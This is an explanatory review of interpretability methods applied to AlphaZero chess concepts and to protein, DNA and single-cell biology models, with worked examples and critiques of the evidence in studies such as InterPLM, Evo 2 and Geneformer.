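The first filter tested whether each concept could be taught. For each vector, Schut and colleagues collected prototypes, which are other positions where the same vector separates the chosen line from a rejected one. They needed a student that could play chess but did not know the concept, so they used the latest checkpoint from AlphaZero's training that agreed with the fully trained network on the best move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student to match the trained network's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the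 rest.

Only 2.4% of the candidates passed this stage. The paper attributes the removal of the rest to the rule for choosing a student, so it is unclear how many of them a student tried and failed to learn.

The student learned the surviving concepts quickly. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, it found the trained network's move about as often as an AlphaZero checkpoint with 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. Any lesson from a stronger player may help a weak one, so Schut and colleagues also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Those students improved much less.

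However, the students trained on prototypes also did better on random positions than the students trained on random positions, so at least part of what they learned from the prototypes was general. The prototypes may simply have been more instructive positions, whatever the concept behind them.

### Was the concept new?

The second filter tested novelty, using the two sets of games from the rank comparison. Singular value decomposition finds the main directions in the activations from each set, in order of importance. Schut and colleagues reconstructed each concept vector as closely as possible from the first k directions of the human set, and again from the first k directions of AlphaZero's set. The novelty score is the reconstruction error with the human games' directions minus the error with AlphaZero's.

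For example, the concept vector (0.6, 0.8) can be approximated using one direction from either set (k = 1). If the human direction is (1, 0), the best reconstruction is (0.6, 0), which has an error of 0.8. If AlphaZero's direction is (0, 1), the best reconstruction is (0, 0.8), which has an error of 0.6. AlphaZero's error is smaller, so the score is positive and the concept passes for k = 1. The filter kept only concepts that passed for every k that Schut and colleagues tried.

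This removed a further 27.1%. Out of 1,000 candidate vectors, the first filter would leave 24 and the second about 17.

The novelty filter is weaker than its name suggests. The vectors came from AlphaZero's games, so AlphaZero's directions had an advantage in reconstructing them, which may be why nearly three quarters passed. Human games are also an imperfect record of human knowledge, since a grandmaster may understand an idea but avoid it because it is risky or takes too long to calculate. Schut and colleagues concede that a concept may be closely related to familiar ones and be new only in the kind of position where it applies. Strong players were needed to judge whether people already knew these ideas.

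### Four grandmasters

The four participants all held or had held world championship titles and ranked in the top 0.004% of internationally rated players. Each of them worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept at each test. A puzzle was a prototype, and an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The study had three phases:

1. The players solved puzzles without help.
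2. They saw the same puzzles again, now with the continuations that AlphaZero had calculated.
3. They solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

Schut and colleagues randomly assigned puzzles to the first and third phases. The players saw no concept labels or descriptions and had to work out from the examples what they were meant to learn. The researchers kept the number of puzzles small because the players had limited time and were expected to analyse each position in great depth.

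| Player | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster made the natural move of developing a bishop to e3 on move nine. AlphaZero instead plays the bishop to g5, where Black can drive it back to e3 by advancing a pawn to h6. The bishop ends up on the same square, but the pawn is now on h6, where it weakens the protection of Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, a loss of three points by the usual count, and have the better position. If the pawn were still on its original square, the same sacrifice would lose the game.

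Players have long known how to provoke a weakness and how to sacrifice a queen, but the combination surprised the grandmasters. They were also surprised that White gives up the queen for a long-term advantage rather than an immediate attack. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero prepares a pawn sacrifice next to its own king, which a grandmaster called "not natural". The player who worked on this concept solved none of four puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's continuations and two of four afterwards. The players' comments were generally appreciative, describing ideas as "clever" and "something new", and one wrote of a "very nice idea which is hard to spot".

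### How much the scores can show

All four players improved, and together they went from 25% correct to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant.

The reported standard error appears to be too small. Every change is a whole number of puzzles, and the changes add up to 11, so with eight rises and two falls, the standard error must be at least about 0.32. At that value, the gain would still be unlikely to be due to chance, but the true standard error may be larger. A simpler calculation ignores the size of the changes. If scores were equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight out of ten would rise about once in 18 tries. This evidence is suggestive, and Schut and colleagues ask readers to treat the study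 only as a proof of concept.

A larger problem is that the grandmaster experiment had no control group, whereas the student-network experiment included a comparison with random positions. Nobody took the third test after studying unrelated puzzles, or after studying nothing. Each grandmaster also worked on different concepts, so a difference between two players could be due to the player, the concept or the difficulty of the puzzles.

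The study had no control group, so the players may have learned something much more general than the concepts. After seeing a dozen solutions in the second phase, a grandmaster would know that the obvious move tends to be wrong in these puzzles and that AlphaZero often prefers a quiet, strange-looking one. That alone could raise the score in the third phase. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but answer that players at this level look for unusual ideas anyway. Their answer is reasonable, but the first player's score of 0 out of 12 suggests that even a world-class player can begin by looking for the wrong kind of move. A general lesson would also have been easier to pick up than three or four separate concepts, because the players saw only about four unlabelled examples of each.

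The scores also measure agreement with AlphaZero. The study did not test whether the players won more games afterwards or whether they could still find such moves a month later.

### What the network's internals added

AlphaZero is a borderline case of microscope AI because its network learned to choose moves, and Schut and colleagues also used its acting policy, the search that turns the network's outputs into moves. But they ran the search only on stored positions, and the moves it chose were used only as data.

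AlphaZero's search complicated the analysis, but it also supplied the rejected lines that the method depends on. A network that predicts a protein's shape does not produce a list of rejected alternatives. Schut and colleagues suggest that their approach could serve as a framework for other systems, but they tested it only on AlphaZero.

It is also unclear how much the network's internals helped the grandmasters. In the second phase they studied AlphaZero's moves, which are outputs, and chess players have learned from engines' moves for years. The researchers used the activations to select the puzzles and group them by concept. But all the concepts came from positions on which two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed, and a random selection of such positions might have taught the players just as much.

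Schut and colleagues did not end up with a statement of what AlphaZero knows, whereas the algorithm for modular addition could be written down. They describe the concept behind the two puzzles above as using tactical threats to achieve long-term aims, but admit that it is not clear exactly what the positions have in common. They also graphed how the concept relates to human ones and found links to gaining space and to recapturing pieces. If the grandmasters learned the concept, they learned it as a skill, the way players pick up patterns from a coach's puzzles.

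The work also interested people in AI safety. A forum post, *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero*, links it to the problem of finding out what a model knows when people cannot check its answers. The post also connects it to the researcher Collin Burns's argument that methods without human labels should still work on systems that surpass humans. Chess is a favourable case for that argument because the rules define the whole domain, so anyone with a strong engine can test a surprising idea by playing it out.

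Other researchers cannot repeat the whole study on AlphaZero, because DeepMind has not released its code or games, and the players' individual answers are private. They could instead search for concepts in Lc0, an open-source program built on the same design. Adding the missing control group would be easier, because Schut and colleagues published all the puzzles from the experiment. Another team could give them to a larger group of strong players, show half of the players AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles in the second phase, and compare the results.

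## Proteins and genomes: known biology found inside sequence models

Testing an idea about a protein is harder than testing one about chess, and may take months of laboratory work. But biologists have large public databases in which experts have recorded what individual parts of proteins and genomes do. Researchers have checked what they find inside models of proteins and DNA against these records, and so far most of it was already in the databases.

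### Predicting hidden amino acids

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein can do, such as bind a metal ion or cut another protein. A protein language model treats the chain as a text and each amino acid as a word. During training, a program hides some of the amino acids, typically 15% according to *Integrating Protein Language Models with Multimodal Embeddings to Accelerate Function Prediction*, and the model assigns a probability to each of the 20 candidates. *A survey of downstream applications of evolutionary scale modeling protein language models* gives the loss, which is again the negative logarithm of the correct amino acid's probability, summed over the hidden positions. Assigning equal probability to all 20 gives a loss of 3.00 per hidden position. ESM-1b, the first model in the ESM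 series, was trained this way on 250 million protein sequences. Interpretability researchers have mostly worked with a later model, ESM-2.

The model receives no information about a protein's shape or function, but both help predict its amino acids. Two amino acids far apart in the chain may touch once it has folded. If a mutation makes one of them bulkier, a second mutation that makes the other smaller can keep the protein working, so the two tend to change together across related proteins. A model that predicts one from the other has learned something about the shape. *Trainable subnetworks reveal insights into structure knowledge organization in protein language models* notes that the better an ESM-2 model fills in amino acids, the more accurately researchers can predict structures with it.

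Early evidence came from attention heads. In some protein models, up to 63% of the strongest attention links connected amino acids close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% expected by chance. *From conservation scores to language models*, the review that reports these figures, warns that they are correlations and do not prove that the models rely on structure. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, point to evidence that protein models mainly store patterns of amino acids that change together rather than the physics of folding.

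### How a sparse autoencoder works

The smallest ESM-2 model has only 320 neurons in each layer, and biologists have names for many more properties than that. A layer can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, so that every neuron takes part in several. Researchers call this superposition, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo it. An SAE has two parts:

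encoder: f = ReLU(E x + b)

decoder: x̂ = D f + c

Here x is the list of activations for one amino acid. The encoder multiplies it by a table of weights E, adds the constants b and sets negative results to zero. The result, f, is a longer list with one number for each feature. The decoder then tries to rebuild x. Its table D contains a dictionary vector for each feature, and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by the activation of its feature, plus the constants c. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to reduce

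loss = (sum of the squared differences between x and x̂) + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first part of the loss penalises poor reconstruction. The second is the sparsity constraint, which works like the penalty in the chess probes but applies to feature activations instead of probe weights.

Take a layer with three neurons and an SAE with four features:

| Feature | Dictionary vector |
|---|---|
| Zinc finger (a fold that holds a zinc ion) | (1, 1, 1) |
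| Disulfide bond (a link between two parts of the chain) | (1, −1, −1) |
| Address label for the mitochondria | (−1, 1, −1) |
| Region without a fixed shape | (−1, −1, 1) |

The first neuron is positive for both zinc fingers and disulfide bonds, so you can't tell from it alone which is present. Suppose the encoder takes the dot product of the activations with each dictionary vector and divides by 3, and all constants are zero. For an amino acid with activations (2, −2, −2), the four results are −0.67, 2, −0.67 and −0.67. After ReLU, only the disulfide feature is active, with a value of 2. The decoder returns 2 × (1, −1, −1) = (2, −2, −2), a perfect reconstruction. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

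Without the sparsity constraint, the SAE could just as well produce a different answer. The feature values (1, 3, 1, 1) give exactly the same reconstruction, because the four dictionary vectors add up to zero. With the constraint, these values have a higher loss, 0.6, so training favours the explanation with a single feature.

Four directions cannot fit into three dimensions without overlapping, and the overlap causes errors when several concepts occur together. If zinc finger is present at strength 2 and disulfide bond at strength 1, the activations are (3, 1, 1). The encoder picks out the right two features but gives them values of 1.67 and 0.33, so the reconstruction is (2, 1.33, 1.33) instead of (3, 1, 1). Superposition works best when few concepts are present at once.

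A real SAE starts with random weights and learns its dictionary during training. Nobody chooses the features in it, and they have numbers instead of names.

Some researchers add further terms to a sparse autoencoder's loss, for example to discourage features from overlapping, as in *A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering*. Others replace the sparsity penalty with a fixed budget of active features. *Interpreting Evo 2*, the interpretability company Goodfire's account of its work on a DNA model, uses a rule called BatchTopK, which keeps the largest feature values across a whole batch of inputs and sets the rest to zero. With an average budget of two features per input and a batch of three inputs, it keeps six values, so a complicated input could have four active features and two simple ones could have one each.

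### Matching features to a database

Simon and Zou trained SAEs on all six layers of the smallest ESM-2 model, using 5 million proteins. Each SAE expanded a layer's 320 neurons into 10,240 features. To find out what the features stood for, they compared them with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, an expert-reviewed protein database. The concepts included binding sites, structural patterns and whole domains, which are sections of a protein that fold as a unit. They measured how well each feature picked out each concept in 25,000 proteins, then repeated the measurement for the matches in another 25,000.

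Their score, called F1, combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of amino acids activating the feature that belong to the concept. Recall is normally the share of the concept's amino acids that activate the feature, but features are often more specific than database labels. One feature activates on just two positions in tyrosine recombinases, enzymes whose labelled domains are hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision is 1, but its recall by the normal measure is 0.011, giving an F1 of 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore measured recall as the share of domains in which the feature activates at least once, which raised this feature's recall and F1 to 1.

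A feature counted as a match if its F1 was above 0.5 in both sets of proteins. This is a fairly low bar. A feature can pass if only 35% of the amino acids it activates on belong to the concept, as long as it activates somewhere in every relevant domain. They applied the same test to single neurons:

| | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Number in each layer | 320 | 10,240 |
| Most matches in any layer | 46 | 2,548 |
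| Different concepts matched | 15 | 143 |

The numbers of matches exaggerate the SAE's advantage because each layer has 32 times as many features as neurons. At most 25% of the features in a layer matched a concept, compared with at most 14% of the neurons. The number of different concepts matched is a better comparison. Having more features also makes chance matches more likely, but when Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights and trained new SAEs on the shuffled model, no feature matched any of the biological concepts.

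For each layer, the researchers trained 20 SAEs with different settings and kept the one whose features best matched Swiss-Prot, which favoured known biology. That is sensible for showing that a model contains known concepts, but another SAE might have been better for finding unknown ones.

A match with a database label doesn't show exactly what a feature represents, either. Three features with similar dictionary vectors all matched the barrel-shaped part of TonB-dependent receptors, proteins in the outer membrane of bacteria. Their F1 scores were 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. Only the first was specific to these receptors. The other two activated on barrel shapes in many kinds of protein, so the label was correct but too narrow for them.

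Adams, Bai and colleagues also trained SAEs on protein models in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (2025), and proposed using the features to generate hypotheses about biological mechanisms. Gujral, Bafna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a third study, *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations* (2025).

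Hou, Liu and Shen (2025), in *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, changed the SAE itself. Functional motifs, short stretches with a particular job, usually involve neighbouring amino acids, so they added a loss term that encourages nearby positions to activate the same features. They used a larger ESM-2 model and 40,960 features, which they compared with 270 experimentally verified motifs. For each motif, they took the best feature and calculated how often an amino acid inside the motif activated it more strongly than one outside. Guessing would give 0.5. The median was 0.88, compared with 0.80 for a standard SAE. Picking the best of 40,960 features inflates both figures, but the comparison is fair because both SAEs had the same advantage.

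One feature matched 17 different motifs, all at the very end of the protein chain. It seems to track something more specific than the end of the chain, because it was active in 96% of proteins with a known motif there but in only 39% of randomly chosen proteins.

### Naming features automatically

Swiss-Prot concepts account for fewer than 20% of the features in *InterPLM*. To describe the others, Simon and Zou used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on a random sample of 1,200 features. For each feature, the procedure was:

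1. Select about 40 proteins that activate the feature to different degrees, including some that do not activate it at all.
2. Give Claude the database entries for some of these proteins, the strength of the activation and the amino acids where it occurs, and ask for a description of the feature.
3. Give Claude the description and the database entries for other proteins, and ask it to predict how strongly each of them activates the feature.
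4. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

The median correlation was 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Descriptions were hardly more accurate for features that matched a Swiss-Prot concept well than for the rest, which suggests that the method is not limited to labeled concepts.

Claude predicted only the highest activation in each protein, not its position, so the test could miss when a description names the right family of proteins but is wrong about which part of them matters. Claude also relied on what biologists had already written about each protein, so it would probably describe an unknown motif in terms of whatever family the motif occurs in.

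*Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) extends automated naming to an SAE for a protein model with 6 billion weights, about 750 times as many as the model in *InterPLM*. A system of GPT-5 agents annotated all 16,384 of the SAE's features, classifying 2,984 as binding sites for other molecules, 3,096 as structural motifs and 1,189 as involved in catalysis. A language model can write a plausible description of almost any list of proteins, so a label needs the kind of test in steps 3 and 4 before anyone can rely on it.

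### Steering one amino acid to change another

Simon and Zou used steering to test whether the model relies on its features. They worked with a pattern from collagen, the protein that gives skin and tendons their strength, in which every third amino acid is glycine. Three features activated on these glycines.

The researchers gave the model a short sequence with a glycine in second place and a hidden amino acid three places later. They raised the activations of the three features only at the visible glycine. They kept the part of the model's activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct, so that its errors would not affect the result. The intervention raised the predicted probability of glycine at the hidden position. In a longer sequence, the effect continued through several more repeats and gradually weakened. Three other features, which activate on glycine generally, changed the prediction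 only at the position where the researchers intervened.

This comparison is good evidence that later layers use the first three features to continue the pattern. Simon and Zou chose the example because the result is easy to measure, and they say that steering more complex concepts remains difficult. A binding site, for example, has no single amino acid whose probability should increase.

### A model of DNA

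Evo 2 applies a similar idea to whole genomes. It predicts the next letter of a DNA sequence. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, and several partners trained it on 9 trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life. The larger version has 40 billion weights and the smaller has 7 billion. Goodfire trained SAEs on several layers of the smaller version and concentrated on layer 26 of 32 because its features looked most interesting on first inspection. The SAE for that layer turns 4,096 activations into 32,768 features.

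To find features for a known concept, the team compared stretches of DNA that contained it with stretches that did not, and looked for features that were more active in the first group. The features they reported include:

- genes that code for proteins, the gaps between genes, and genes for the RNA molecules that help build proteins
- the boundaries between exons and introns, the parts of a gene that the cell keeps and those it cuts out
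- short patterns resembling the sites where proteins attach to switch genes on or off
- helices and sheets, the basic elements of protein structure, although the model never saw a protein sequence as such
- prophages, which are viral genomes that have inserted themselves into the DNA of bacteria.

All of this is rediscovery, since biologists had already defined every concept on the list. The evidence for most of them is agreement with existing annotations, which Goodfire measured with Simon and Zou's version of F1. The team also used the exon and intron features to mark out genes in the woolly mammoth genome, which was not in the training data. The marks fell in the right places, but this test is easier than it sounds because mammoth genes have much the same layout as those of other mammals. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), the version published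 in *Nature* in March, refers to representations "associated with biological features", which is about as much as the evidence supports.

The prophage feature is the most closely studied. In a part of the genome called a CRISPR array, bacteria store DNA fragments from viruses that infected them, separated by short repeats. The feature activated on these fragments as well as on prophages, and it still activated when the team replaced the fragments with scrambled letters. The team took this as a sign that Evo 2 had connected the fragments with viruses and had not just memorised viral sequences. But the scrambled letters contain no viral sequence, so the activation there must depend on the surroundings, probably the repeats. The feature may partly detect places where viral DNA usually occurs.

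An independent group then tested how well the feature works across many bacteria. Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026), in *LAMBDA*, ran it on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. In some genomes it marked the prophages cleanly, and in others it was noisy or activated elsewhere. They scored each method with a coefficient that is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for chance:

| Method | Score |
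|---|---|
| The single Evo 2 feature | 0.636 |
| A classifier trained on Evo 2's activations | 0.680 |
| geNomad, a conventional detection tool | about 0.79 |

One feature out of 32,768 comes remarkably close to matching a classifier trained on labelled examples, but geNomad is the better choice for someone who only wants to find prophages.

Two other 2026 studies give reasons for caution. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* used the same SAE to look for features linked to genomes of biosecurity interest. The researchers selected the features and displayed them on the same data, so they describe the results as candidate associations that nobody has independently validated. *Hidden State Genomics* uses SAEs on all 24 layers of a different DNA model, the Nucleotide Transformer. The matches between features and known regulatory regions varied by layer, and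 the study concluded that they were not enough to establish cause.

### New claims and how researchers checked them

When a feature activates where the database has no label, either the feature is wrong or the database is incomplete. Simon and Zou looked into several such cases. One feature activates on a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a short motif found in a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. Simon and Zou looked up the exception in InterPro, another protein database, and found a reference to a Nudix motif. A second feature led them to a missing label for a domain found in protein-cutting enzymes, and the InterPro data again supported the feature.

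InterPro confirmed that the proteins contain the motif or domain, but not that it lies where the feature activates. These are useful corrections to Swiss-Prot but not new biology, because another database already had the information.

In a third case, a feature activates near the binding sites of certain bacterial enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. Only one of these proteins had labelled binding sites, so Simon and Zou used its labels to propose sites for a sugar compound and a magnesium ion in the others. No database could confirm these proposals, and Simon and Zou say they need further validation. A laboratory could test a proposed sugar site by changing its amino acids and measuring whether the enzyme still binds the sugar.

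Hou and colleagues used other researchers' laboratory measurements of how thousands of mutations affect the stability of 412 protein domains. Using 70% of the domains, they selected 1,404 features that helped predict stability. They then predicted the effects of mutations in the remaining domains, which had little sequence in common with the first group. These predictions had a median rank correlation of 0.61 with the measurements. The unaltered ESM-2 model reached 0.43 on all 412 domains.

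This supports the claim that the selected features are related to stability, and it is the strongest test of a new claim about protein features among these studies. It doesn't reveal a rule for what makes a protein stable, because 1,404 features are too many to read as an explanation. Hou and colleagues also used the method to design more stable domains, but they evaluated the designs only on a computer.

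In DNA, the Evo 2 team noticed that the prophage feature activated in some regions that geNomad had not labelled as viral. The regions contained genes that often occur in prophages, such as those for enzymes that insert DNA into a genome, which makes the finding plausible. Lindsey and colleagues examined a larger set of candidates of this kind, 305 regions outside the known prophages that at least two of the DNA models in their comparison had flagged. They reviewed every region by hand, looking for the genes a virus needs:

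| Verdict | Regions |
|---|---|
| Likely virus | 22 |
| Possible virus | 92 |
| Weak signs of a virus | 113 |
| Other mobile DNA, or probably not a virus | 78 |

Even among the regions that at least ten models had flagged, fewer than half turned out to be likely viruses. Many of the rest seem to be other kinds of mobile DNA, which resemble viral DNA in composition. The 22 likely viruses probably mark real gaps in the reference data, but they came from the models' predictions, not from a study of the models' internals, and the evidence for them is again a comparison with known genes.

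Some sequences generated by Evo 2 have worked in laboratory tests. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a progress report that appeared with the *Nature* article, describes 285 designs for viruses that infect bacteria, 16 of which multiplied and slowed the growth of their intended hosts. Researchers also had the model write DNA that would be accessible to the cell's machinery in a chosen pattern, inserted it into mouse stem cells and measured a pattern close to the intended one. Neither experiment used the SAE features. Goodfire hoped the features could guide such designs, but in 2025 it reported only early signs that this works.

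## Single-cell models: correlation where gene regulation was sought

The protein and DNA models were trained on sequences. The foundation models Geneformer (2023) and scGPT (2024) were trained on measurements of gene activity in individual cells, about 30 million cells for Geneformer and 33 million for scGPT. A cell makes RNA copies of its active genes, and laboratories can count the copies of each gene. Geneformer receives a cell's genes ranked by activity, while scGPT receives the genes with their activity levels. Both are transformers trained to predict part of a cell's profile from the rest.

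Biologists want to know which genes control which. Some genes carry the instructions for transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. A model that predicts one gene's activity from the others might have to learn these connections, and researchers hoped to read them from its internals. The developers of both models presented this as a key application, using the attention weights between pairs of genes as a map of regulation.

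### Why two genes can rise together

Two genes are co-expressed if their activity rises and falls together. Suppose that gene A controls both B and C. B is always twice as active as A, and C is always one unit more active than A:

| Cell | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 4 |

B and C are perfectly correlated, although neither affects the other. A model trained on these cells could predict C without error by halving B and adding 1.

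Now an experimenter switches off B in cell 3. The model's rule predicts that C will fall to 0/2 + 1 = 1, but C stays at 4 because A is still at 3. The table would look the same whether A or B controlled C, so a model cannot learn from it which one does. In real data, random variation sometimes helps to tell such cases apart, but the measurements are noisy and may miss gene A.

The direct way to find out whether one gene regulates others is to change it and measure them. Biologists do this on a large scale with CRISPRi, a technique that turns down a chosen gene. One data set covers about 2,000 such knockdowns in more than 640,000 cells of K562, a leukaemia line.

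### Attention compared with simple statistics

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, used these knockdowns to test the attention weights. If attention reflects regulation, genes with a strong attention link to the knocked-down gene should be more likely to respond. The score is the probability that a gene that responded ranks above one that did not, so guessing gives 0.5. Kendiukhov compared Geneformer's attention with ordinary correlation and with properties of single genes, in K562 cells and in a line of retinal cells:

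| Used to predict which genes respond | K562 | Retinal cells |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Variance of the gene's activity | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| Three single-gene properties together | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| The same three properties plus attention | 0.895 | 0.942 |

Variance measures how much a gene's activity differs between undisturbed cells. It does not depend on which gene the experimenters knocked down, so it contains no information about which genes control which others. It probably works because some genes respond to almost any disturbance. Attention did better than correlation in the retinal cells, but there too it added nothing beyond the single-gene properties.

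Ablation supported the same conclusion. Kendiukhov ranked Geneformer's 324 attention heads by how well they matched TRRUST, a database of transcription factors and their known targets. Removing the 50 best heads lowered the K562 score only from 0.704 to 0.701, while removing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697.

The study's title slightly overstates this evidence. Equal scores for attention and correlation do not prove that the two contain the same information, and attention in the later layers did match TRRUST better than chance. It is unclear how much of that match is independent of the genes' overall activity. After correcting for that activity, about 24% of the match remains in one of the paper's analyses and 97% in another. The study also lacks a positive control, a case where regulation is known to be present and the method finds it. Kendiukhov acknowledges this, and adds that a model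 could store knowledge of regulation somewhere other than in its attention.

### A catalogue of features

Kendiukhov's *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) covers more of the network. He trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of every layer of both models and obtained 82,525 features for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT. To label each feature, he checked whether the 20 genes on which it was most active overlapped with a known group of genes in five databases more than expected by chance. One feature in Geneformer's first layer was most active on genes such as MKI67, TOP2A and AURKB, which are active when a cell divides.

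By this test, 52% of Geneformer's features and 31% of scGPT's matched at least one known group, such as a pathway, a set of interacting proteins or the targets of a transcription factor. These matches are evidence of organised biological knowledge, but co-expression alone could produce them. Genes that work together tend to be active together, so B and C from the example could end up in the same feature even though neither controls the other.

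Kendiukhov also removed 50 of Geneformer's features, one at a time. The median removal changed the model's outputs 2.4 times as much for genes in the feature's labelled group as for other genes, so the model uses at least some of these features. In scGPT the ratio was 0.98, which is almost no difference, but there he had to replace the real activity levels with a constant, which probably weakened the effect.

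To test for regulation, Kendiukhov ran Geneformer on cells in which experimenters had knocked down one of 100 genes, 48 of them transcription factors in TRRUST. Features changed significantly for 92 of the 100 knockdowns. If the model had learned regulation, the features that changed should represent the known targets of the missing transcription factor. They did for only 3 of the 48 transcription factors (6%), well below the 30% he had set as the threshold for success.

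K562 cells are all of one kind, so the autoencoder might have had too little variety to learn from. Kendiukhov trained another on a mixture of K562, immune, kidney and lung cells. This time 5 of the 48 transcription factors passed, but none of the original three did, which looks more like chance than a weak signal.

He concludes that the limitation lies in Geneformer, not in the method. The second autoencoder does not establish that, because it had the same design and was evaluated with the same test. The test was also hard to pass, because on average only two or three features responded to a knockdown, each feature was represented by 20 genes, and TRRUST lists only a fraction of the true targets. Applying the test directly to the measured changes in gene activity, without any model, would show how many of the 48 transcription factors could have passed.

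### Tracing connections between features

In a companion paper, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), Kendiukhov removed selected features and recorded which features in later layers changed. He found 96,892 such connections across both models and several kinds of cells. For example, removing a DNA repair feature in Geneformer weakened a next-layer feature for the DNA damage response and another for the structures that pull chromosomes apart during cell division. This resembles a known process in which a cell with damaged DNA stops dividing.

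In the main analyses of each model, the two features shared a database term in about 53% of the connections where both had labels. Some features had more than a hundred terms each, which makes this figure less impressive. The method only measured effects on later layers, so all 300 connections from DNA damage to cell division had to run from an earlier to a later layer. The paper nevertheless takes their direction as evidence that the model reproduces the order of events in the cell.

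In a stricter test, Kendiukhov turned the connections into predictions about pairs of genes and could check 282,250 of them against the knockdown data. The predicted direction of change was right 56.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the predicted size barely correlated with the measured size (0.038). For 36 of the 599 knocked-down genes, the predicted targets responded more often than other genes at the usual 5% threshold, but about 30 would pass that threshold by chance. The paper also lists 29,864 connections missing from the reference databases as candidates for new biology, but given these results, few of them seem worth an experiment.

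In these two studies, Kendiukhov mostly picked features with clear labels. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) avoids that bias by tracing all 4,065 regularly active features in one layer of Geneformer. Eight of the 20 most connected features had no label, so an analysis of only labelled features would have missed them. However, unlabelled features were no more common among the most connected ones than in the layer as a whole, where they made up 46%. The unlabelled features might represent unknown biology or be intermediate steps in the model's arithmetic.

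In the same paper, Kendiukhov amplified features that are more active in mature immune cells and measured whether the model's output for immature cells moved towards that of mature ones. Each of the three features he tested in the last layer moved the output in that direction in every cell, but the shifts were tiny, around 0.001 to 0.002 on a scale where 1 means identical profiles. Most of the features from earlier layers moved the output away from that of mature cells. These results describe the model's predictions, and no laboratory has tested whether real cells would respond similarly.

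### Predicting what a perturbation does

Researchers can also test, without looking inside a model, whether it has learned which genes control which. If it has, it should predict what happens when an experimenter changes one of them. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared very simple methods with five foundation models, including Geneformer and scGPT, and two other deep learning models.

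Their first task used K562 cells in which experimenters had turned up 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The researchers trained the models further on all the single genes and 62 of the pairs, then had them predict the other 62 pairs. The simple competitor adds up the separate effects:

prediction for A and B together = activity after A + activity after B − activity in undisturbed cells

If a gene's activity is 5 in undisturbed cells, 7 after turning up gene A and 6 after turning up gene B, the prediction for turning up both is 7 + 6 − 5 = 8. This method assumes that the two genes never interact and uses no data on pairs, yet all seven models had substantially larger errors.

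The more interesting cases are those where the combined effect of A and B differs from the sum of their separate effects. Across the 124 pairs, the benchmark identified 5,035 such interactions out of a possible 124,000. None of the models found them better than a method that always predicts no change from unperturbed cells. For most genes, scGPT's predictions hardly varied across perturbations.

The second task was to predict the effect of perturbing a gene that had not been perturbed in the training data. None of the models that could attempt this consistently beat a simple linear model, or even the average of all the responses in the training data. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) also found that a simple baseline beat the best deep learning methods.

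Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to check their code. CPA's developers sent a correction, but it made the model's predictions worse, so the researchers kept the original version. Still, the benchmark used only four data sets, and the cells included cancer cells, which Geneformer's developers had left out of its training data. Geneformer was also not designed for this task, so the researchers had to add a linear component to turn its activations into predictions.

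Other researchers blame the measures of accuracy. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* makes this case in its title. Most genes barely react to a given perturbation, so a method that predicts the average response can score well while missing the few genes that matter. *Diversity by Design* (2025) argues that this also pushes models towards the average during training, and reports that giving more weight to the informative genes improves them. *Systema* points out that scores can also make models look too good. Perturbed cells tend to differ from undisturbed ones in ways that many perturbations share, and a model can score well by learning only this common pattern. A review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, considers the matter undecided. Even on a better measure, beating an uninformative baseline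 does not show that a model has learned which genes control which.

### When the mechanism is missing

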